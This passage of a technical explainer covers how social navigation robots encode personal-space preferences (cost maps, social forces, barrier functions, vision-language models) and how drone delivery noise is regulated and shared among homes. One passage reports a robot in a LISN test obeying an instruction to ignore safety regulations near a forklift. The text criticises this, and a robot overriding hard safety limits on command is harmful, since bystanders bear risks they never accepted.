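The costs are equal when *w* is 1.5 / 0.7, or about 2.1, and the robot takes the detour at any higher value. With the pooled value of 3.9 from the invented comparisons, the direct path has a cost of 12.7, well above the detour's. With 2.2, the value for people who walk without a stick, the detour's cost is lower by only 0.04 seconds, so a slightly longer detour would reverse the decision.

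Adding a hard minimum distance of 0.6 metres prevents the robot from taking the direct path, even if the operator sets *w* to zero. If the robot's estimate of the person's position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the planner has to aim for 0.7 metres to be sure of keeping 0.6.

The planner needs the penalty even with a hard minimum. If *w* were zero and the planner could choose any distance, the robot would pass everyone at exactly 0.6 metres, because leaving more room would take longer without reducing any penalty.

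If a parked van blocks the detour, the only path left is the forbidden one, and the robot must wait.

### Social forces

The physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published the social force model in 1995 to describe how pedestrians move. It does without candidate paths and treats a walker's aims and surroundings as forces. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LISN*, use this version for a robot:

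F = F_desired + F_obstacle + F_social + F_group

Some controllers calculate four forces, add them up and move the robot accordingly. One force pulls the robot towards its goal, one pushes it away from obstacles, one governs its reaction to other people and one governs its behaviour around groups. Designers build in a preference by changing the strength of a force or how quickly it fades with distance. A common choice for the push from a person is *A*e^(−*d*/*B*), where *d* is the distance, *A* sets the strength and *B* sets the reach. If *B* is half a metre, the push is about four times as strong at 0.5 metres as at 1.2 metres.

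The calculation is fast, at about 5 milliseconds per update in *LISN*, but it does not guarantee a minimum distance from people. A strong pull towards the goal can outweigh the push away from a person. Opposing forces can cancel out and leave the robot standing still. The model assumes that people will react to the robot much as they react to each other, which may be wrong for a machine they have never seen.

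The forces can also push a robot somewhere it shouldn't go. In *G2-Nav*, Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran a social force planner six times along a crowded 150-metre campus corridor. The planner spent less time close to obstacles than any of the five others, partly because it kept to the middle of the road or headed for the car park alongside. A supervisor had to stop it at the car park boundary 13 times.

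### Cost maps

A cost map divides the ground into small squares and gives each one a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. The planner looks for a route with a low total. To represent personal space, designers raise the numbers of the squares around each person.

The egg-shaped model that Ribeiro and Macharet use for floor position is one such bump. Directly in front of a person, behind them or to the side, its height at distance *d* is

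cost = e^(−*d*² / 2σ²)

For someone standing still, σ is 0.5 metres in front, 0.33 at the sides and 0.25 behind. The penalty for a robot half a metre away is therefore 0.61 in front of the person, 0.32 beside them and 0.14 behind them. Golchoubian and colleagues found anxiety about being followed, so a robot that often drives behind people may need a larger σ at the back.

The bumps are one part of the whole map. Liao and colleagues calculate the cost of each square as

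C = λ₁C_goal + λ₂C_obs + λ₃C_obj + C_trav

The four terms penalise distance from the goal, obstacles, closeness to people and other relevant objects, and ground where the robot shouldn't drive. The weights λ set the trade-off between the first three. Liao and colleagues chose them by trying many combinations on one long recording from SCAND, the campus driving dataset. They then used the same values on their own campus, without asking pedestrians there how much room they wanted.

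Some search methods are guaranteed to find the route with the lowest total penalty on the map, but that route can still be rude. If two people are talking face to face, 2 metres apart, the penalty from each person falls to about 0.14 at the midpoint, for a total of about 0.27. That is less than half the penalty for driving half a metre in front of one person, so the space between them looks like a good way through on the map. To avoid this, the software has to recognise that they are talking and either add a penalty for passing between them or forbid it.

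### Hard limits and barrier functions

Constrained optimisation combines hard limits with costs. In the survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), the planner looks for the path with the lowest cost among those that satisfy

d(x_k, h_k) ≥ d_min

for every nearby person and every time step *k* in the plan. Here x_k is the robot's position at that step, h_k is the person's predicted position and d_min is the minimum distance. The cost includes progress towards the goal and can include comfort and how clearly the movement shows the robot's intention.

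Any solution keeps the robot at least the minimum distance from everyone's predicted position. It may still come closer to someone's real position, because a pedestrian can swerve just after the robot has made its plan. There may also be no solution, so the designers need to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

A control barrier function checks each movement command instead of a whole path. Let *h* be the remaining margin, *d* − d_min. The robot may issue a command only if

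dh/dt ≥ −α*h*

The margin, which is the robot's distance from a person minus the required minimum, may shrink no faster than α times its present size. With a minimum of 0.6 metres and α at 1 per second, a robot 1.6 metres from a standing person may approach at 1 metre per second. At 1.1 metres it must slow to 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.6 metres it must stop approaching. If α is 0.5 per second, a robot approaching at 1 metre per second must start slowing at 2.6 metres instead of 1.6. So α determines when the robot brakes, and researchers could choose it by letting people experience several values.

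The check usually works as a filter between the planner and the wheels. It passes on any command that meets the condition and replaces any other command with the closest one that does. Mathematically, a robot that starts outside the limit never crosses it, provided that its distance measurements are accurate, its brakes respond in time, and the person doesn't approach faster than it can back away. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second towards a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second can reach it whatever the filter does. A workable rule therefore has to forbid the robot from closing the gap, because the filter can't stop the person from doing so.

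*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) combines barrier functions with a vision-language model. The model infers safety rules from camera images, the software works out which areas those rules affect, and the barrier function enforces the rules there. The guarantees are probabilistic and allow for errors in perception. However, the people nearby may reject a rule even if it is perfectly enforced, and a barrier function can't detect that.

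### Learned policies

A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into movements or a short path. It gets its preferences from the demonstrations or rewards used in training. A policy can run quickly and pick up habits that nobody wrote down. For example, *Narrate2Nav* (Payandeh, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2025) uses written descriptions of scenes during training to teach the network to recognise social cues. The deployed robot then doesn't have to wait for a large model to write out its reasoning.

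Learned policies depend on the street resembling their training data, and on their own they don't guarantee a minimum distance or polite behavior. Fang and colleagues tested two such policies. One was trained on several large datasets, including SCAND, but often drove the robot straight toward its goal through spaces that people were using. The other drove the robot into a ladder in a scene where someone was standing on it to clean a glass wall. Designers can add a barrier filter after a learned policy to enforce a minimum distance, but the filter won't stop the robot from cutting into a queue unless someone has marked the queue as off limits.

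### When the robot freezes

Roboticists call it the frozen robot problem when a robot stops because its planner classifies every path as unsafe, although a person would get through. A crowd or the parked van in the worked example could cause this.

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide meets someone 0.5 metres wide walking down the middle of a pavement 2.4 metres wide, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side. The robot needs 1.2 metres, 0.6 for its own width and 0.6 for a gap between it and the person, so its planner finds no way past. If the person moved over by 30 centimetres, as many people would without thinking, there would be 1.25 metres and the robot could pass.

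Uncertainty can freeze a robot on a wider pavement too. A 3.4-metre pavement leaves 1.45 metres on each side of the person, which is enough. But if the person could drift 40 centimetres either way before they meet, a cautious planner counts on only 1.05 metres and stops the robot. Predictions are less certain further into the future, so a planner that looks further ahead can freeze the robot sooner unless it allows for people reacting to the robot.

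Cooperative prediction makes that allowance by forecasting the robot's and the pedestrians' movements together, so Fang and colleagues include the robot in their prediction network. Their controller also adapts a standard method in which two parties on a collision course each make half of the change needed to avoid colliding. In their version, the robot makes more than half of the change when a pedestrian is heading towards it.

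The danger is that the planner relies on pedestrians to move out of the robot's way, as they already do. Someone looking at a phone may not move, and someone in a wheelchair may have no room to. A designer could cap the distance the planner counts on people to move, for instance at 30 centimetres for a walker who has clearly seen the robot and at zero for a wheelchair user or anyone the software can't classify.

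Another remedy is to relax some limits in a stated order. The robot might first try the other side of the pavement. After 10 seconds, it might accept a gap of 0.45 metres if it slows to 0.3 metres per second. If that fails, it could back up to a wider spot or call a remote operator. The hard limit in this design is 0.45 metres, and the organisation deploying the robot should publish that figure instead of 0.6.

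Many planners instead relax limits by adding a steep penalty for breaking them. Suppose the planner adds 100 seconds to a path's score for each metre of passing distance below 0.6. Passing at 0.5 metres then adds 10 seconds, and with *w* at 3.9 the direct path in the worked example scores 22.7. The robot would wait up to about 13 seconds for the person to leave before squeezing past. This is easy to compute, but a long enough expected wait outweighs any penalty, so designers still need a final limit that no delay can override.

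The robot can also ask for passage. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, count saying "excuse me" as politeness when a narrow hallway forces a robot into someone's personal space. The request works only if the person can hear it, understand it and move. It makes sense for a robot to ask once, wait for a response and then try something else. Operators should count responding to these requests as work that pedestrians do for the robot.

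### Legible movement and giving way

Legible movement lets an observer tell early what the robot will do. This differs from predictable movement, which is what someone would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. The most predictable way to pass someone may be to drive straight and turn at the last moment, but until then the person can't tell which side the robot will take. A legible robot moves over sooner, even if this makes its path a little longer.

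One way to score this is to estimate how likely an observer would think the robot's real intention was at each moment, and give more weight to the early moments:

legibility = Σ f(t)P(t) / Σ f(t)

Here P(t) is the probability that the observer assigns to the robot's real intention after seeing its path up to time *t*, and f(t) is the weight. Suppose two robots pass on the left, one turning late and the other early, and an observer guesses the side once a second for five seconds. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the late turner, and 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 for the early one. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the late turner scores 0.57 and the early one 0.87. Researchers can estimate the probabilities with a model of human judgement, or by pausing a video and asking people to guess.

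A planner can also penalize movements that people find hard to interpret, and it should avoid those that suggest the wrong intention. On the Singapore campus, a planner designed to follow pedestrians made a sudden right-angle turn, probably because it had misclassified an approaching group as people going its way. Another planner, which considered only obstacles, stopped abruptly in front of a group instead of giving way early.

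Rules for giving way help because they settle in advance who goes first and on which side. Francis and colleagues point out that without a norm there is no reason to prefer the left or the right, but a shared choice prevents conflicts. Designers can write "keep right" as a hard constraint or as a small penalty. A penalty is usually better because it lets the robot break the rule when a wheelchair user needs that side.

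If a robot always gives way, it and a polite pedestrian can both end up standing still, as when two people step the same way to avoid each other. Francis and colleagues argue that a considerate robot sometimes has to take the initiative, for example by inviting someone to enter a lift first. In a doorway, the robot could back up half a metre and stay there, which makes its intention clear and leaves the doorway free.

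### Context changes the right answer

Francis and colleagues treat the weight of each principle as dependent on context. Their example is a hospital robot bringing a doctor an emergency drug, when arriving on time matters more than politeness. In the worked example, the hospital might lower *w* to 1. The direct path would then cost 10.7 seconds, less than the detour, but the 0.6-metre minimum would still rule it out. If hospital staff think emergencies justify a closer pass, they should agree beforehand on a lower minimum and on how the robot will warn people, rather than leave these decisions to the planner.

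Queues need a different form of preference. A robot may fit through a 1.5-metre gap between two people waiting, and raising *w* slightly won't reliably keep it out. The software needs to treat the queue as one object and close the gaps to the robot. If the queue blocks the whole pavement, the robot may have to ask before crossing it, as a person would.

Most people accept a closer pass on a narrow pavement than in an open square, and Francis and colleagues note that people also come closer to each other in narrow corridors. A close pass is reasonable for someone who can turn sideways, but a wheelchair user can't. It may be more considerate for the robot to wait at a wide spot before entering the narrow stretch.

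A prediction covering only 2.4 seconds comes too late to help a robot decide whether to enter a long, narrow stretch. In that time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a person coming towards it at 1.4 metres per second cover less than 6 metres between them. If the stretch is 20 metres long, the robot will already be inside it when the planner predicts a conflict. Designers can mark such stretches on the robot's map and program the robot to enter only when it can see that the far end is clear.

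### Vision-language models as judges of context

Programmers can't list in advance every situation involving queues, photographs or ladders that a robot might meet. Vision-language models can recognise many of these situations without being programmed for each one, but they are slow. Cai and colleagues put the delay at anywhere from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, while a robot among people typically needs to update its movements about ten times a second. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers 4 metres during a 4-second delay. Most of the recent systems therefore use the model to influence the plan and faster software to handle immediate reactions.

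In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, a model chose among paths that had already passed a collision check. Fang and colleagues tested the robot in four scenes staged with actors: a person cleaning a glass wall from a ladder, two people walking and talking while a third walked alone, two people taking photographs, and several people queuing at a vending machine. In three trials of each scene, the robot never entered the space the researchers had marked as belonging to the activity. An earlier system, which used a model to score only the next movement, failed to reach the goal within 90 seconds in the walking and queuing scenes.

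These results show that the robot can recognise and act on some common situations, but not that people liked how it behaved. The researchers defined the correct behaviour themselves and used measures of interruption partly to avoid relying on surveys. The preferences also came from a larger model, GPT-4o, which chose the best paths in 4,851 scenes from SCAND. The researchers then trained the robot's smaller model to make the same choices.

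Liao and colleagues' model scored each relevant person or object from 1 to 5 for how strongly the robot should avoid it, and the score set the height of its bump in the cost map. The model could also give a score of −1 to someone walking the same way as the robot, which made the robot tend to follow them. In tests on SCAND recordings, the planned paths were on average 0.55 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 1.12 metres without the scores. When the researchers added a 4-second delay, the planner kept about 82% of this improvement.

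They then compared six planners in the campus corridor, with six runs each. The supervisor paused the robot when it was about to hit something or enter the car park:

| Planner | Average time | Time within 0.3 m of an obstacle | Collision pauses | Car park pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 392 s | 11.9 s | 2 | 0 |
| Social force | 352 s | 4.4 s | 3 | 13 |
| Following pedestrians | 322 s | 8.1 s | 6 | 7 |
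| Learned from videos of people | 403 s | 16.6 s | 15 | 9 |
| Path choice (Fang and colleagues) | 518 s | 10.2 s | 10 | 11 |
| Scored cost map (Liao and colleagues) | 278 s | 6.9 s | 0 | 0 |

The scored cost map was the fastest planner and the only one that needed no pauses. But its developers ran the test, and they tested Fang and colleagues' method with the general-purpose model they used for theirs instead of the one trained for the task, so the comparison probably understates what path choice can do. The closeness figure includes walls as well as people, and the developers did not ask pedestrians for their opinions. Pedestrians whom the robot followed might have viewed it less favourably.

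A separate safety check monitored the area the robot would cover in the next 1.5 seconds and made it react to anything the rest of the system hadn't identified. It intervened ten times during the campus runs, or about 20 times an hour. At that rate, a robot relying only on the slower software would regularly miss something close to its path.

In *LISN*, Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to change the strengths of the social forces and add costs to the map. The model took 7.1 seconds on average to answer. In simulated hospitals and warehouses, the robot succeeded in an average of 91.3% of runs across five tasks. In one, it followed a doctor, moving closer when it fell too far behind and backing off when it came too near. The designers had written the settings for each mode into the model's instructions, so the model mostly chose between known behaviours. An inspector could check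 those settings, which would be much harder with a learned policy.

In one task, the robot was told to hurry to a forklift and that it could ignore safety regulations and signs. It succeeded every time without a collision. This is a good result for a test of obedience, but the people working around the forklift never agreed to the exemption. In a real warehouse, it would be safer for the robot to give less weight to courtesy when a user is in a hurry but still obey its hard limits.

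The models also misread scenes. For *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025), at least five people answered multiple-choice questions about each of 60 scenes from SCAND, such as where a pedestrian was going and whether the robot should give way. The best vision-language model matched a randomly chosen person's answer 62% of the time, compared with 64% for simple rules based on people's positions. Because people disagreed with each other, the highest possible score was 74%, which required always giving the most popular answer. The models did worst on questions about where people were, where the best model scored 56% and the maximum was 71%.

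Developers have since replaced those models, so designers can learn little about current ones from the scores. They can learn more from the kinds of error that the 2026 systems still make. Fang and colleagues' model uses only the current camera image, so it can miss the part of a long queue that lies outside the camera's view. It can also make mistakes when several activities happen at once. Liao and colleagues' model sometimes gives every object the same score, which makes the robot too cautious.

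These errors are a good reason to let a model add protection but not remove it. It could keep the robot from cutting through gaps in a queue or give a person on a ladder more room, but the minimum distance would stay fixed. If the model responds late, the planner can use a cautious default, as Liao and colleagues' planner does for people it has only just detected. An overcautious model can still freeze the robot in a doorway, so designers also need to limit how long the robot can block the way before backing out.

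## Limiting drone noise and deciding whom flights pass over

A drone that moves away from one house usually moves closer to another, whereas a sidewalk robot can often give one pedestrian more room without taking it from anyone else. A drone's route planner therefore needs a limit on the noise any home may receive and a rule for choosing which homes to fly over when every route passes over somebody.

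### From one flight to a daily average

The sound exposure level (SEL) of a flight compresses all its sound energy into one second. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management*, a different group from the one behind the stop-distance test, calculate it from the sound level *L* in each second of the flight:

SEL = 10 log₁₀ Σ 10^(Lᵢ/10)

Decibels are logarithmic, so the formula converts each level to energy, adds the energies and converts the total back to decibels. A drone that produces a steady 65 decibels at someone's window for 10 seconds has an SEL of 75. If it flew past at half the speed and took 20 seconds, the SEL would be 78, because doubling the energy adds 3 decibels. An SEL is usually higher than any reading on a sound meter during the flight, so the two can't be compared directly.

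The equivalent level (Leq) spreads the energy of all the flights over a period of *T* seconds:

Leq = 10 log₁₀ Σ 10^(SELᵢ/10) − 10 log₁₀ T

It is the steady level that would deliver the same total sound energy as the separate flights. Over 24 hours, *T* is 86,400 seconds and the last term is 49.4.

The day-night average sound level (DNL) is a 24-hour equivalent level with 10 decibels added to each event between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Ten decibels is a tenfold increase in energy, so one flight at night counts as ten by day. If every flight has the same SEL,

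DNL = SEL + 10 log₁₀(N_day + 10 N_night) − 49.4

Each night delivery counts as ten, so a hub that makes 1,000 deliveries by day and 15 by night counts as making 1,150. A flight at 9:59 p.m. counts the same as one at noon. California uses a variant that counts each flight between 7 and 10 p.m. as three.

### The American limits of July 2026

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a company may deliver parcels by drone. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) covers such deliveries nationwide. An operator whose plans stay within the assessment's noise limits does not need a more detailed noise analysis for each new site, but it must still submit noise measurements for its aircraft.

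Limits on drone noise start from the FAA's general test for aircraft noise. An increase is significant if the day-night average sound level (DNL) at a home, school, hospital or other noise-sensitive place rises by at least 1.5 decibels, to 65 decibels or more. For example, a rise from 63.5 to 65 decibels is significant, but a rise from 50 to 64 is not.

To apply this to drones, the agency considered a home near an airport where the DNL is already 63.5. Adding 59.7 decibels of drone noise brings the total to 65, because the sound energies are added, not the decibels. Drone noise below 59.7 can't cause a significant increase, whatever other noise there is. Where there is no other aircraft noise, drones alone would have to reach 65 to cause one.

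The agency had measurements for 11 drone models. At each distance from the hub it used whichever model was loudest, and it assumed that every drone left and returned directly over the same home. This gives the following distances from the take-off pad:

| Deliveries a day | Drone noise falls to 59.7 dB at | Drone noise falls to 65 dB at |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 ft (30 m) | 42 ft (13 m) |
| 100 | 156 ft (48 m) | 71 ft (22 m) |
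| 200 | 234 ft (71 m) | 110 ft (34 m) |
| 500 | 363 ft (111 m) | 202 ft (62 m) |
| 1,000 | 490 ft (149 m) | 282 ft (86 m) |
| 1,150 | 593 ft (181 m) | 302 ft (92 m) |

The setback comes from the 59.7-decibel column. For 1,150 deliveries, the most the assessment covers for one hub, the FAA rounds the setback up to 600 feet. The FAA makes this distance binding through the document that sets out what each operator may do. A company that wants more deliveries or a closer hub must use data on its own aircraft to show that the noise would stay within the same bounds.

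The last two rows show that setbacks have a limit. Going from 1,000 to 1,150 deliveries increases the setback by more than 100 feet, because noise barely falls with distance at that range. For the model that is loudest in cruise, take-off and landing add no noise by 611 feet from the pad, leaving only the sound of drones flying past. Moving the hub farther away won't help a household that stays under the route. This cruise noise sets the cap of 1,150 deliveries, because it would reach 59.7 decibels by itself with slightly more flights.

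A drone making a delivery exposes the customer's neighbours to far more noise than one flying over, because it descends, hovers and climbs again. For a home 33 feet (10 metres) from the delivery point, the FAA estimates that one delivery a day produces a DNL of 48.8 decibels, compared with 29.0 for one delivery that only passes overhead. The nearby delivery therefore produces as much sound energy at the home as about 95 passing ones. The agency assumes at most five deliveries a day to one address, a number it considers unusual. Five would produce a DNL of 55.8 decibels at the same distance.

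This assumption suits detached houses better than apartments. The assessment lists the open space around apartment buildings as a possible delivery area, and 20 deliveries a day to a shared courtyard would produce 59.9 decibels at windows 50 feet away. That exceeds the level the agency uses to keep hubs away from homes, so it would make sense to treat a busy courtyard like a small hub.

### Whether a delivery counts once or twice

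A drone that returns by the same route passes over each home twice. The FAA assumes that it does, and describes 1,150 deliveries as 2,300 overflights. But its calculation adds the highest cruise SEL, 78.4 decibels, only once for each delivery:

78.4 + 10 log₁₀ 1,150 − 49.4 = 59.6

That is just under the 59.7 threshold. If 78.4 is the SEL of a single pass, the sum should use 2,300 passes, which gives 62.7. The limit would then have to fall to about 580 deliveries. (Rounding the SEL to 78, as the agency does in its summary, gives 59.2 and 62.2.)

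The agency's wording could mean that 78.4 covers either one pass or all the flying in one delivery. The agency calls it an overflight level and explains it with corrections for a single flyover, which suggests one pass. However, it also says that its DNL formula takes an SEL for all the flying in one delivery, and that its measurements include flight in both directions.

The hub figures support the second reading. They cover both departure and return, and for the drone that is loudest in cruise, they fall to its cruise level at 611 feet. If one pass produced 78.4 decibels, two would add up to at least 81.4 under the route. The published limit is therefore probably consistent, with each pass at about 75.4 decibels. A council can check by asking the operator for the SEL of one pass and doing the calculation itself.

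### What an average hides

The rule's cap would permit 2,300 drone passes over a single home between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., or about one every 23 seconds. The FAA calls this "highly unlikely" because delivery ranges are limited and operators vary their routes. No operator has proposed more than 1,000 deliveries a day for one hub, and those would go to many addresses.

In a quiet suburb with a DNL of 45, the full 1,150 deliveries would raise the level to nearly 60. That increase of almost 15 decibels would not be significant because the result is below 65. The agency has a lower category, "reportable", for changes that must be disclosed for some air traffic decisions, though disclosure doesn't oblige anyone to fly less. The category includes a rise of 5 decibels to a level between 45 and 60, which about 85 deliveries a day by the loudest drone would cause in this suburb.

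Residents also hear flights one at a time. One delivery a day with an SEL of 78.4 produces a DNL of 29, which is lower than the background noise in most bedrooms, but the people underneath can hear the drone clearly. Because DNL is an average, a few loud flights and many quiet ones can produce the same value. The quietest of the 11 models has a cruise SEL of 58.5, almost 20 decibels below the loudest, so it could make about 98 times as many deliveries for the same DNL. This would be roughly 112,000 a day, or two every second from morning to night.

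No hub could launch that many. But the FAA lets operators exceed 1,150 deliveries if the noise stays within the modelled level, so the permitted number rises as drones get quieter. A limit based on noise would not protect the people in Boucher's focus groups who dreaded a sky full of drones.

Averaging over a year can also hide busy days. The agency divides a year's deliveries by 365, so an average of 1,150 a day means 419,750 a year. An operator that flew only on weekends could make about 4,000 deliveries on each of 104 days and report the same average.

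DNL also does not account for the extra annoyance of drone noise. If the 6-decibel difference from NASA's listening test applied to these aircraft, accounting for it would cut the cap by three quarters, to about 290 deliveries.

Under the same assessment, operators must keep every flight at least 1,000 feet from a bald eagle's nest during the breeding season and at least 150 feet from known bat roosts. Homes have no minimum distance from a route, only a limit on yearly average noise.

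### Why regulators keep using averages

Limiting the number of flights also has drawbacks. A limit of 50 flights a day would apply equally to barely audible drones and loud ones, so it would give operators no reason to buy the quieter model. An average noise level lets a regulator compare aircraft and hub sites on one scale, and combine drone noise with noise from an existing airport.

Most research linking noise to annoyance, disturbed sleep and heart disease uses average noise levels. A regulator who stopped using averages would have much less evidence for deciding how many flights are too many.

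But that evidence doesn't support a limit as high as 59.7 decibels. Gao and colleagues reproduce the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1971 findings on how communities react to noise above their usual daytime background. Sporadic complaints appeared when the average noise was 3 to 8 decibels above the background, widespread complaints at 7 to 19, and threats of legal action at 18 to 24. In a suburb with a background of 45 decibels, the noise from 1,150 deliveries would be 14.6 decibels above the background, well within the range for widespread complaints. The noise from 300 deliveries would be 8.8 decibels above it, which is also in that range.

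The findings are more than fifty years old and predate delivery drones, so they can't predict complaints precisely. But they suggest that background noise matters a great deal, and the American test takes little account of it in quiet places.

A regulator could limit both the average noise level (DNL) and the number of flights a day above a stated SEL, and also set hours without flights. The limit on the average protects people from loud aircraft, and the limit on the count keeps quieter aircraft from flying over constantly. Residents can also check the count themselves, which they can't easily do with a DNL.

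### European guidance

The European Union has focused more on the noise drones make than on the neighbourhoods they fly over. It limits the sound power (the total noise a machine gives off) of drones under 4 kilograms sold for low-risk flying, with higher limits for heavier models within that range. Manufacturers can test sound power before sale, but it doesn't account for how high or how often a drone will fly.

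Most delivery drones are too heavy for these classes or need a separate authorisation because of how they fly. In 2023 EASA published guidelines on measuring the noise of such drones weighing up to 600 kilograms. The guidelines give operators and authorities a common method but set no noise limit.

The European Union measures neighbourhood noise with an average that adds 5 decibels to evening noise, normally from 7 to 11 p.m., and 10 decibels to night noise. A delivery at 8 p.m. therefore counts about three times as much as an equally loud one at noon, whereas the American day-night average (DNL) counts both the same. EU law requires authorities to map noise around large airports, main roads and railways, but leaves the limits to each country.

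The World Health Organization's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018) recommends keeping aircraft noise below 45 decibels, measured as Europe's day-evening-night average. According to FAA figures, about 40 daytime deliveries by the loudest drone bring a home to that level. The American noise limit allows nearly thirty times as many deliveries.

The health organisation's figure is a recommended level for protecting people's health, while the American figure determines when the law requires a fuller environmental study. The health evidence also comes from people who live near airports, and nobody yet knows whether small drones have the same effects at the same average noise level. But a council would be mistaken to read "no significant impact" as a finding that residents won't be disturbed.

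### Making each flight quieter

An operator can lower the noise under a route without cancelling flights. The FAA adjusts the SEL for altitude by

12.5 log₁₀(H₁ / H₂)

where *H*₁ is the height at which it measured the drone and *H*₂ the height at which the drone will fly. The agency lists the current Amazon model as flying at up to 377 feet. By this formula, going from the 225 feet that Amazon adopted over Richardson to 375 would lower the SEL directly below by 2.8 decibels, almost as much as halving the number of flights. Homes off to the side may gain less. Flying faster also helps, because the sound lasts for a shorter time, provided that the rotors don't get louder.

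Park, Elfar and colleagues (2025) built noise limits into a flight planner in *Certified Learning-Enabled Noise-Aware Motion Planning for Urban Air Mobility*. They worked entirely in simulation, modeling Airbus's Vahana, an electric aircraft much larger than a delivery drone. One detailed simulation of its airflow takes one to four days, far too slow for planning a flight on demand, so they trained a neural network to predict the noise at any point on the ground from the aircraft's speed, rotor speed, height, distance and direction.

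A network that predicts drone noise can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a case nobody tested. To bound the error, researchers used the fact that noise generally increases with speed and decreases with distance. The noise levels for a slow, distant aircraft and a fast, close one must therefore bracket every case in between. They built this pattern into the network and added simulations wherever the gap between neighbouring cases was too wide. The worst possible error was between 5 and 8 decibels, depending on direction, compared with 9 to 20 when they spaced the simulations evenly.

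The planner builds a route from short segments and rejects any segment that would exceed a noise limit at any of three listening points. Each point has one limit for the noise level at any moment and another for the average over a period, so either a brief loud noise or prolonged moderate noise can rule out a route. With limits of 45 decibels at any moment and 43 on average, the simulated flight took 60 seconds. With limits of 35 and 30, it took 65 seconds because the aircraft flew around the middle listening point. With limits of 22 and 20, it flew higher, slowed down, avoided all three points and took 90 seconds.

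Lowering the momentary noise limit by the first 10 decibels added 5 seconds to the flight, and lowering it by another 13 added 25 more. The strictest limits are below the background noise of almost any city, so a council would have little reason to demand them. The middle case gives more reason to think that quiet routes need not be slow, though it involved one aircraft and three listening points.

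The guarantee that flights comply has a weakness. If the prediction can be 8 decibels too low, the planner should aim for 37 decibels to be sure of staying under 45. Park and colleagues instead give a formula that subtracts the error as sound energy:

10 log₁₀(10^4.5 − 10^0.8) = 44.999

This lowers the limit by about a thousandth of a decibel. A flight the planner approves could then reach almost 53 decibels in the worst case. Subtracting the decibels directly would fix the guarantee but make the limits stricter, so trips might take longer than the published times.

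### Concentrating or spreading flights

Even when an operator makes every flight as quiet as it can, some noise remains, and somebody has to live under it. Suppose 200 deliveries a day by the loudest drone pass over 100 homes, giving those homes a DNL of 52. If the operator sent half of the flights over another 100 homes, each group would have a DNL of 49, because halving the sound energy lowers the level by only 3 decibels. The first group would hear half as many drones, but 100 households that previously heard none would hear them every day.

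Concentrating flights on a few routes has practical advantages. The operator can follow a motorway or cross an industrial estate, where few people live and the drones are harder to hear. A small, known group is also easier to compensate with money or better windows. But the households under those routes bear the whole burden of a service that the rest of the town uses, and they didn't volunteer for it.

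Spreading flights is fairer in that respect, but it hardly works near the hub. Suppose 1,000 deliveries a day leave in all directions for addresses more than a kilometre away. About 80 of them pass within 50 metres of a home 200 metres from the hub. At 1 kilometre, the number falls to about 16, because the same flights are spread around a circle five times as long. The hub's location therefore largely determines how many flights pass near the closest neighbours, and only people farther out benefit much from varied routes.

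The operator could also use the two routes on alternate days. Over a year each group would still have a DNL of 49, but every household would have no drones overhead every other day. Some people may prefer predictable quiet days to a small, permanent reduction in noise. The average doesn't measure that preference, so a city would have to ask residents, for example with a choice experiment.

### Rules for sharing the noise

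To choose between routes by calculation, a planner needs a measure of harm. Gao and colleagues use the number of decibels by which aircraft noise exceeds a neighbourhood's background, and count no harm if it is lower. With a background of 45 decibels, and 100 homes under each route, the 200 deliveries can be divided like this:

| Routes | Homes affected | DNL at each | Excess over 45 dB | Total excess, all homes |
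|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 | 7 | 700 |
| 2 | 200 | 49 | 4 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 | 46 | 1 | 400 |
| 8 | 800 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Total annoyance is lower with one route than with two, because the second route adds more annoyance than it removes from the first. It is lower still with four routes, because the excess at each home almost disappears. So although spreading flights is commonly said to increase total annoyance, spreading them widely enough can reduce it.

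The zero in the last row is hard to believe. Each of those 800 homes would still have 25 deliveries a day, and people could hear every pass against 45 decibels of background noise. An average makes spreading flights widely look harmless, which is a good reason to count audible flights as well.

Philosophers and economists use the term "utilitarian" for the rule that minimises total harm. The main alternative is to minimise only the burden on the worst-off home, which in this example always means spreading the flights. Applied strictly, that rule would allow a large increase in noise for thousands of people to spare one household a fraction of a decibel.

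Two other rules fall between these extremes. In the first, the planner uses the average but limits how far good results for some people can make up for bad results for others. If *u* is a home's welfare, *u*_min that of the worst-off home and Δ a chosen gap, the formula of Gao and colleagues amounts to

F = (1/n) Σ min(uᵢ, u_min + Δ)

The planner treats no one as more than Δ better off than the worst-off person. With one route, half of the 200 homes have 7 decibels of excess noise and half have none. If Δ is 3, the planner counts the quiet homes as having an excess of 4, which makes the average 5.5. Two routes would give every home an excess of 4, which is a lower average, so the planner splits the flights. If Δ is more than 6, it keeps the single route. A council can discuss Δ in plain terms, as the difference in noise between neighbours at which fairness should start to outweigh total noise.

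The second is alpha-fairness, which replaces the threshold with a gradual preference for helping people who are worse off:

F = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α)

When α is 0, the planner maximizes total welfare. As α rises, it gives more weight to gains for the worst-off, and at very high values it considers only them. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the planner uses the sum of the logarithms of *u* instead. Suppose welfare falls from 1 with no excess noise to 0 with an excess of 25 decibels. The planner then keeps all flights on one route when α is 1 and splits them when α is 2. Few residents could say whether they favour an α of 1 or 2, so this rule is harder to debate in public than a gap in decibels.

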